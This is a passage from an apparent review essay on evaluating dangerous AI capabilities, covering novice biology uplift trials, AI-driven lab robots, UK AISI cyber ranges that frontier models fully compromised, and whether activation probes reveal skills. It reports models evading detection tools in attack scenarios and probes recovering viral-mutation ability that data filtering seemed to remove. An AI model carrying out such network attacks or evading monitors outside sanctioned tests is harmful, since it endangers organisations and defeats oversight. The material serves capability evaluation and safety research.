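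This reanalysis also gives some support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices can't recognise bad advice, though that matters less if the advice improves. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. Much of the evidence for large effects comes from one organisation, SecureBio, whose researchers took part in this reanalysis and the computer-based study and built the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench.

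The two trials also counted success differently. The computer study gave credit for each correct answer, while the laboratory trial counted only people who completed all three tasks. A model could therefore help with many laboratory steps and barely change the number of people who succeeded.

On one computer task, unlike the others, the AI users scored slightly below the internet group (0.534 versus 0.582). For this task, the researchers gave all participants the published paper that contained the key method. AI may have helped on other tasks largely by finding information, an advantage that shrinks when everyone has the same information. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

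### When the person holds the model back

In the computer study, models working alone often beat novices who were using models. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 0.253, compared with 0.325 for experts without AI and 0.492 for the best model alone. The novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers or overruled good ones. Novices with AI did better than the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, scoring 0.278 compared with 0.211.

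The laboratory trial shows signs of the same problem. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The AI group was less convinced in the eighth week than in the second that the models were helping, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

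Users with some training might get more from the same models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience changed the benefit of AI, but they recruited only novices and could make this comparison only for the task of growing cells.

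### What the laboratory trial can rule out

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a certain size if the effect is real. Active Site planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, which would have given 90% power with about 75 people in each group. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Those changes would raise a completion rate of 6.6% to roughly 12% or 17%.

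The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have greatly reduced novices' chances of success or more than doubled them. To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined results from all the tasks after the trial ended. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

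Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes, with some confidence, that the models of mid-2025 did not have a large effect. That is a fair reading, but the result does not rule out a smaller effect or set an upper limit on what a determined person could achieve. The participants' work was easier than a real attempt because they didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or connect the separate tasks into one project, but harder because they couldn't study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help.

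Both trials used models from 2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to one of its authors, writing for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so studies like it will usually describe models that developers have already replaced. It also established how well novices do without AI, which gives later trials a baseline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

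### Agents with laboratory equipment

A robot can replace some of the manual skill that novices lack. Liu and colleagues tested this by having o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, write programs for a real liquid-handling robot. A human assistant sent the model photographs of the equipment, told it where the materials were and ran its programs. When a program contained an error, the assistant passed on the error message, and the model consistently fixed the problem on the next attempt. All three experiments produced the intended DNA.

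The model did better with the real robot than in the simulation because it corrected its errors better, not because it had any new biological knowledge. In the simulation, it had software for checking its work but didn't always use it thoroughly. With the real robot, the assistant kept sending it error messages until the program ran.

Three successes are encouraging but don't establish a high success rate, because a system that succeeds half the time would succeed in all three attempts one time in eight. The experiment also used a commercial kit that came with instructions and test material, and a person supplied information that an independent agent would have to find.

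*Words to World* (2026) describes a simulated biology laboratory that removes some of this help. The agent sees camera images but is not told what each container holds. It performs one operation at a time with limited supplies, and equipment may fail. If an operation might have only partly worked, the agent has to look again to work out what happened before it retries. An agent could know the whole procedure and still fail by repeating a step that had already succeeded.

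Real automated laboratories still depend on people for this kind of recovery. Some now run experiments around the clock, but graduate students have to step in when the robots go wrong (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

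Design work is moving faster. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Claude would not need manual skill to use such designs if someone else did the physical work.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes an arrangement that neither novice trial tested, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and then pays trained staff or an automated "cloud laboratory" to carry it out. The novice's lack of hands-on skill would hardly matter, so the computer study would be a better guide than the bench study to what the novice could achieve. However, the laboratory's staff could notice a suspicious order and refuse it.

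## Exploit knowledge and complete cyber operations

In the laboratory studies, a person or a robot had to carry out the model's ideas, but in cybersecurity the model can do everything itself because every step happens on a computer. An AI agent can look for a weakness in a program, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the weakness), run it and read the result. Software can usually check whether the attack worked, which leaves less room for argument about what counts as success.

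Cybersecurity is a cleaner test than biology of whether a model that knows the facts can do the work, because a lack of physical skill can't be why it fails. The cause of a failure is still ambiguous, though.

### Questions, puzzles and simulated networks

The simplest tests consist of questions about attack techniques and defences. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) uses several existing sets, including CyberMetric, with about 10,000 multiple-choice questions, and SecEval, with more than 2,000. A model needs no tools to answer them. Jin and colleagues treat a multiple-choice score as an upper limit on what a model could recall unaided, since the right answer is among the options.

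In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model must exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". This requires it to use tools, try ideas and respond to the results. *Cybench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such puzzles from four competitions. Each puzzle mostly tests one skill and is guaranteed to have a solution.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network. The model has to get from a starting point to a distant goal, and information it finds on one machine may become useful only much later, on another. It therefore has to keep track of which machines it controls and decide when to abandon an approach.

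Some failures show up only in these longer operations. A quiz can't reveal them, and a short puzzle gives them little time to develop. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, lists several in *CyScenarioBench*, its set of multi-stage scenarios based on real incidents. Models lose track of earlier information, choose the wrong branch, follow plans that lead nowhere, act on wrong assumptions about a system's state, or fail to fix problems they caused. According to Irregular, a model may do well at each stage of an attack separately but fail completely when it has to link them.

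### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tested their cyber skills since 2023, first with questions in a chat window, then with puzzles, and later with simulated networks called ranges. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

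Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
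| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2 of 10 |

The average for GPT-5.5 comes from a chart described by The Decoder. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps across its ten attempts, and its three successes account for 96 of them. Its seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 of the 32 steps, or just over half.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to draw strong conclusions from differences this small. The evidence of improvement is clearer on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

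The earlier failure on Cooling Tower also shows how easily a range score can mislead. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided little evidence about its knowledge of industrial systems. From the score alone, an evaluator might have concluded that the model didn't know enough about them.

### More computing per attempt

AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on The Last Ones. Models completed more steps on average as they used more tokens, and AISI expected this trend to continue beyond the limit. More tokens help because an agent on a range can usually try something else after a failed step, until its budget runs out. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, one wrong answer spoiled the result.

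The token budget also affects results on short tasks. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its collection of single-skill tasks, to keep scores comparable over time. Without this limit, the latest models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they could manage. The newest models also gained the most from larger budgets, so a tight limit understates their abilities more than those of older models.

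The cost to an attacker is modest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

### A network with no planted weakness

AISI put weaknesses in both early ranges for models to find. For its next major test, Zero Energy, AISI spent five months building a better-protected network with the security company SpecterOps, and did not plant an attack route through it. AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on December 1, 2026.

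Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

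GPT-6.2 Astra was also much faster and cheaper than its predecessor. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for a successful run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The models' goal was to take control of the part of the network used for research, and they received no instructions on how to do it. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. As with the random numbers that Sinha and colleagues used, a search of the models' internals before the test couldn't have found the way in, because nobody had written it down. General knowledge of computer systems surely helped, but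 the models had to discover the decisive facts during the attack.

### How well did knowledge scores predict success?

Few tests compare a model's answers to questions with its performance on a cyber range. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 with models that included GPT-5 and two of their own company's products, alias0 and alias1.

| Model | SecEval questions | CyberMetric questions | Cybench puzzles | Ranges |
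|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias0 | 78% | 88% | 14% | 30% |
| alias1 | 72% | 89% | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 87% | 28% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71% | 88% | 10% | – |

Knowledge scores were almost useless for telling these models apart. All four scored between 87% and 89% on CyberMetric, but their puzzle scores ran from 10% to 31%. For the three models that attempted the ranges, the SecEval ranking was the reverse of the range ranking.

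Three models are too few to show that knowledge makes a model worse at attacks. There were only ten ranges, so solving one more or one fewer changes a score a lot, and all ten were simpler than AISI's. The company also had an interest in how its own models compared. Every model in the table already knew a lot, so the comparison can't show how a model that knows very little would perform. Some knowledge is probably necessary, but above that level the knowledge scores bunch together and success depends on something else.

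Puzzle scores predict range results better than question scores do, but both stop distinguishing between models as they approach 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved all 35 Cybench puzzles that Anthropic uses, yet Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos Preview also solved AISI's six longest single-skill tasks, which would each take an expert an estimated eight hours or more, on every attempt. A newer version of Mythos Preview still failed to finish The Last Ones in four out of ten attempts.

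Results from models with downloadable weights show that scores on single-skill tasks can overstate how well a model carries out a long operation. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's single-skill tasks. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the single-skill tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. It also notes that a model that stalls may lack the technical skill for that step or may be unable to sustain a long operation.

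Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the sharpest comparison, reporting both models' average success on isolated tasks and on the multi-stage scenarios. The last row adds AISI's results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
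| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of finished runs |

In the first two rows, GPT-5.6 Sol looks nearly as capable as its successor. Its much lower score on full scenarios is partly due to small errors adding up. If a scenario consisted of 21 independent steps and a model succeeded at each 94% of the time, it would finish about 27% of scenarios, which matches GPT-5.6 Sol's score. But by the same arithmetic, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on two of the isolated sets, should almost never fail, and it failed 41% of the time.

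Its weakness at evading detection may explain some of those failures, since Irregular's scenarios include monitoring tools that react to an intruder. Evasion can't explain the improvement between the two models, because their evasion scores were practically the same while success on the scenarios doubled. The isolated tasks have probably become too easy to reveal differences that still matter, and GPT-6 Astra is probably also better at planning and recovering from mistakes.

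### How much of the gap is left

By December 2026, the strongest models could take over a small, well-protected simulated network without human help every time they finished a run. On networks without active defenders, these models have nearly closed the gap between knowing about attacks and carrying one out. The gap closed quickly, given that in February the best model completed, on average, only half the steps on a much easier simulated network.

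The gap is wider for real products. Irregular's FrontierCyber test gives models up-to-date software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite", and Irregular reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

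This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result. Under one of OpenAI's two definitions, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. This definition is based on what a model can do rather than how many questions it can answer. AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached the threshold. The two findings are compatible if "hardened" covers a wide range of difficulty, from a carefully configured network of standard products to the best-defended devices on the market. Zero Energy is closer to the carefully configured network.

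### What simulated networks leave out

The most important thing missing from these tests is an active defender. AISI's earlier ranges had no defensive software and did not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI defenders to respond to an intrusion. A competent security team would have a lot of time during a 15-hour run to notice the intruder and cut off its access, so success rates against a staffed network could be much lower. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests need to include active defenders for this reason.

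Other features made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had to turn off a Windows security feature because it worked badly with the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.

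Some omissions may have made the task harder. The network had no real employees for an attacker to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in real organisations. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use and which could help either side. AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might improve the results. We can't calculate the net effect of these factors, so a completion rate on a range isn't an estimate of the success rate against a real company.

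There is also some evidence from outside the simulations. AISI used models to look for weaknesses in a real cloud computing set-up, and one model found an attack that combined five independent steps, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that agents using models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026.

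Criminals also use agents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency wrote that the agents' tools offered only what a typical attacker could already get. AI gave these attackers speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost.

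## What concept probes can show about skills

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours to take over AISI's Zero Energy network. A probe can read a model's activations in a fraction of a second, so evaluators would save a lot of time and money if probes could tell them what a model is able to do. A sceptic would argue that they can't:

1. A concept probe reads one labelled property from one internal state.
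2. An executable capability is a property of how a model behaves over many states, including how it responds to tool results and recovers from mistakes.
3. Nobody can infer how a model behaves over many states from a reading of one.
4. So no probe reading can establish that a model has an executable capability, or rule it out.

A probe reads a model's current state, but the property it reads can concern later behaviour. For example, researchers can train a probe to predict what a model will do 20 steps later. A single reading can therefore give information about a long stretch of behaviour, if the model's current state contains that information. Researchers can also apply the probe again at every step.

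The second premise describes long tasks well. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to classify the mistakes in agents' failed runs. The agents never recovered from their first decisive mistake in 69.5% of runs and never noticed it in 38.5%. In about 43% of failed runs, problems built up gradually, with no single turning point. Whether an agent recovers depends on states that don't exist when the task begins. But the premise is false for single-prediction tasks, some of which are hazardous.

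The third premise is the weakest. An eye test can show that someone can't read road signs, even though it can't show that they drive well. Similarly, a probe could rule out a capability if it showed that the model lacked information that the task requires and the model couldn't get elsewhere.

The conclusion also leaves out the possibility that a probe reading could be evidence for or against a model's success at a task without being proof. Experiments on game-playing networks, on predicting success and on genome models test how strong that evidence can be.

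### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search algorithm. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move after processing the board once. They asked whether it works out future moves or only recognises familiar patterns.

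Researchers selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela, a chess-playing neural network, solved and a weaker version of it did not. Each puzzle had one best line of play, in which Leela makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. Leela keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and a probe used these lists to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

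The researchers used activation patching to test whether Leela relied on this information. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, and ran the network on the altered position. Then they copied the activations for one square at one layer from that run into the network's run on the original position. If the network's preferred move changed, that square must have held information the network needed.

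Patching the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct move, on average, by enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no obvious role in the puzzle would have lowered a 50% probability only to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in that component to zero would have cut a 50% probability to 18% or less.

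A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move. But the probe was less accurate for moves further ahead, and the effects of patching varied greatly with the type of puzzle.

These experiments refute the strongest version of the sceptic's third premise, because they revealed part of how the network solves hard puzzles. They don't show how good the network is at chess, since the researchers chose only puzzles that it solved and so already knew the outcomes.

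Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the same network got wrong. They fed each layer's activations directly into the network's output stage to see which move it would have produced if it had stopped there. They found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not.

Look-ahead was working normally in these positions. Probes could still decode the future moves, and patching the squares involved in those moves still affected the output. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87.3% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. The network's second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move the network chose in 97.0% of the puzzles. When the researchers adjusted the activations to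 counteract the preference for safe moves, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

The network did not play the winning move in any of the 8,648 puzzles, so an evaluator who found the look-ahead mechanism and inferred that it would play that move would have been wrong every time. Looking only at the network's moves, though, would have led an evaluator to miss how close it was to solving the puzzles. For a dangerous capability, missing this could be the more serious error, since anyone with access to a model's weights can adjust its activations.

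### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in planner.

Researchers trained probes on the activations of a network playing a box-pushing game. For each square on the grid, some probes predicted which way the network would next push a box off it, if at all. Others predicted the direction from which the network would next step onto the square. The correct labels depended on what the network did in the rest of the game, so the probes had to predict behavior many moves ahead. Together, their predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes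 given only the board did much worse, so the network's activations must have made the plans easier to read.

The researchers then tried to replace the network's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They added the probes' weights to the activations to mark the squares on the short route as ones the network would never use and to direct it towards the long route. For comparison, they made the same changes with weights from untrained probes.

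| Layer | Own path: trained probes | Own path: untrained | Box's path: trained probes | Box's path: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The percentages are how often the network solved the level by the longer route. The trained probes succeeded far more often than the untrained ones, so the network was evidently using the plans the probes had detected.

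Two other findings support this. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as its plans became readable.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a Sokoban-playing network plans. Certain activations store future moves, and connections between them extend a path forwards from each box and backwards from each target. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can form.

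Sokoban is the best case for internal evidence about a skill. Researchers can read the network's plan, change it and partly explain how the network builds it. But these results aren't enough to calculate how many levels the network solves, so researchers have to measure that by having it play.

The game also makes it unusually easy to carry out a plan successfully. The whole board is visible and every push has a predictable result, so a model that follows a correct plan will solve the level. In contrast, agents on Zero Energy couldn't see the whole network at the start, and a pin set by a robot arm may not stay set.

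Jenner and colleagues also had the advantage that they could guess what look-ahead would involve, because people have written chess programs by hand for decades. Researchers have no comparable knowledge of which internal variables an agent needs to break into a computer network. Even in chess, failing to find look-ahead would not have ruled out good play, because a neural network can handle many positions by recognising patterns.

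### Predicting success before the answer

An evaluator may not need to understand a skill if a probe can predict whether the model will succeed. *No Answer Needed* (2025) tested this by applying linear probes to activations recorded after a model had processed a question but before it began to answer. The approach worked well for factual questions, but on a set of school mathematics problems the AUC for separating successes from failures was only about 0.6 to 0.7, according to a later paper, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026).

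Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes directly on records of which problems each model had solved. One of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, has three settings for how much reasoning it writes before answering. The table shows its results on mathematics, where a problem counts as solved if the most common of five answers was correct.

| Reasoning | Problems solved | AUC: linear probe | AUC: nonlinear probe | AUC: wording of the question alone |
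|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe did better at every setting than a classifier that saw only the wording, so the activations held information that the wording did not. But the probe became less accurate as the model reasoned more. The sceptic would expect this, since longer reasoning adds more states between the reading and the answer.

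The nonlinear probe complicates this explanation because it recovered most of the loss at the highest setting. Some of the information may still have been in the activations, in a form that a linear probe couldn't detect. In a related test at the same setting, though, the nonlinear probe was worse than the linear probe at predicting the share of attempts that would succeed. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the true shares, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe's.

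A probe like this might be measuring the model's ability or just how hard people find a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two on about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes recovered the human ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the models' own success rates with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. The probe still predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did, so it detected something specific to the model.

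### Ability or difficulty on long agent tasks

Probes can sometimes predict failure well from the first few rounds of a long task, even though prediction should be harder when much more can happen after the reading. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) applied probes to small models playing a text-based crafting game and shopping in a simulated online store. In the crafting game, the probes predicted eventual failure after a single round with an AUC of 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. For one model in the store, the AUC rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 by the third.

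In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) tested agents that fix problems in real software. A linear probe on the agents' activations could predict whether the program in its current state would pass its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83. Probes could also predict the results of future edits better than chance up to about 25 steps in advance. The agents made a median of only two edits per run, so a program's status often wouldn't have changed in those 25 steps, which may explain part of that result.

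Both sets of results could come partly from recognising hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* with two programming tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times and succeeded nine times on the first and once on the second. A predictor could match these failure rates without looking at the agent, by rating every attempt at the first task 10% likely to fail and every attempt at the second 90% likely.

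Across both tasks, ten attempts succeeded and ten failed, which gives 100 pairs of one success and one failure. In 81 pairs, the failure came from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. It ranks one pair wrongly. In the other 18, both attempts were at the same task and their scores are tied, so each pair counts as half right. The AUC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90, but the predictor does no better than chance at ranking attempts at the same task.

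Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues express this as a formula:

AUC(all) = w × AUC(same task) + (1 − w) × AUC(different tasks)

Here, w is the share of pairs in which the same model made both attempts at the same task. In the data, w was never more than 0.07%, so the usual AUC contained almost no information about why a model succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another. In one large collection of coding runs, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task had an AUC of 0.945 overall and exactly 0.500 within tasks.

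They then trained probes on the activations of two open models, using runs from Silva and colleagues' collection in which each model attempted 500 coding tasks ten times. Within tasks, the probes' average AUC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, the data ruled out an AUC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal. The activations also revealed which software project the agent was working on, in some cases perfectly, which would help a probe recognise hard tasks.

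This doesn't overturn the findings of Silva and colleagues, because they mainly asked whether the current program worked, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried to predict the outcome of a whole run from its first ten turns. But Silva and colleagues' main check, retraining the probes on shuffled labels, can't rule out task difficulty as an explanation, since shuffling also breaks the link between a task and its usual outcome.

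Task difficulty may also explain much of the success reported in *Doomed from the Start*. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest this but didn't repeat the experiment. Using features of the agents' visible behaviour, they also found that failures were easier to predict in weaker models. Across 17 models, the within-task AUC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models in *Doomed from the Start* were small, so the probes may have detected runs that were going wrong, not only hard tasks.

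Prediction also becomes easier later in a run. In one set of runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the AUC within tasks rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents doing long research tasks, where measures of the model's uncertainty clearly separated successes from failures only near the end. The sceptic is therefore close to right about strong agents on long tasks, where early readings barely predict which attempts will succeed.

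Evaluators testing a model's capabilities want to know its success rate, so predicting the outcome of a particular attempt may be the wrong goal. A task is hard for a model if the model's success rate on it is low. A probe that could measure difficulty for a particular model would therefore measure that model's ability.

However, evaluators can get much of this information without a probe. In the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, the two open models' success rates on the 500 tasks correlated at 0.863, so one model's results were a good guide to which tasks the other would tend to fail. They also cite a predictor that used only task features and reached an AUC of 0.841 on tasks that were not in its training data.

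Success-prediction probes are also limited because they learn from recorded successes and failures. To train one for a dangerous task, an evaluator would first have to run the model on similar tasks many times, and those runs would already give a direct estimate of its success rate. If the model had never succeeded, the probe would have no successes to learn from. An evaluator could train the probe on easier tasks, but would then have to assume that the same signal predicts success on harder ones. AUC also measures only how well a probe ranks cases, so a probe could have a perfect score whether the model succeeds on 1% of tasks or 90%.

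### When the probe does the task

For some tasks, a probe's output is itself the answer the task requires. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for models trained on genetic sequences instead of text. They applied it to Evo 2. To make that model safer, its developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms when assembling its training data.

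In one test, Evo 2 had to rank mutations in viruses by their laboratory-measured effects. The score is a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. The usual method estimates each mutation's effect from the probability the model assigns to the mutated sequence. With this method, the unmodified model scored 0.034, which suggests that the filtering had worked. Fine-tuning on viral sequences raised the score to 0.164.

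Wei and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the unmodified model's activations, using 5,600 mutations with known effects. The probe scored 0.159 on about 148,500 others, almost the same as the fine-tuned model. The two figures come from slightly different sets of mutations, but the unmodified model's own score was also low on the probe's set. Fine-tuning hardly improved the probe's results, so most of the information the probe used was already in the unmodified model's activations.

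Unlike the model, however, the probe was trained on thousands of correct answers. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model with no special training on genetic sequences. Evo 2's probe scored 52.8% higher, which implies a score of about 0.104 for Llama's. A probe could therefore reach roughly two-thirds of Evo 2's score without a genome model. On a second test, predicting a measured property of whole viruses, Evo 2's probe reached a correlation of 0.46, 77% higher than Llama's.

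All these scores are low in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.159 accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation in the rankings, and Wei and colleagues write that the model's abilities are "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes". But the experiment is a counterexample to the sceptic's second premise. The task is one prediction from one input, so the model and probe together can do it, with the success the researchers measured. An evaluator who had tested only the model's own scoring would have concluded that the filtering had removed this ability.

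The result doesn't extend to tasks that require a long sequence of actions, for three reasons. A probe chooses from answers its designers fixed in advance, whereas an agent has to write commands, programs or messages that nobody has listed. A probe also has to be trained on correct answers, and in a long task the correct action depends on everything that has happened so far. Finally, one prediction about a mutation doesn't affect the next, but an agent's actions change the situation it faces.

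Even if someone got around the first two problems by training a probe to choose the right action from a fixed list most of the time, the probe's errors would add up over a long task. Its accuracy might also fall after an error, because it would then face situations unlike its training examples. A probe that chooses actions is part of the agent, so the way to test it is to run the agent.

A probe that predicts well could still help with a longer project. If an agent or a person can produce many candidate designs, using the probe to rank them may reduce the number they have to test. The probe's score would be direct evidence about the ranking, but not about whether anyone could produce the designs or do the rest of the work.

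### Two probes that don't measure capability

Readers could easily mistake two 2026 studies for capability tests, because one has "capability" in its title and the other applies probes to complete agent runs. Both methods are named TACIT, but neither study is about tacit knowledge.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations show what a request requires. They classified requests by whether answering needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. For example, answering "Can you set a new alarm for me at 17:15?" changes something in the world but needs no outside information or processing.

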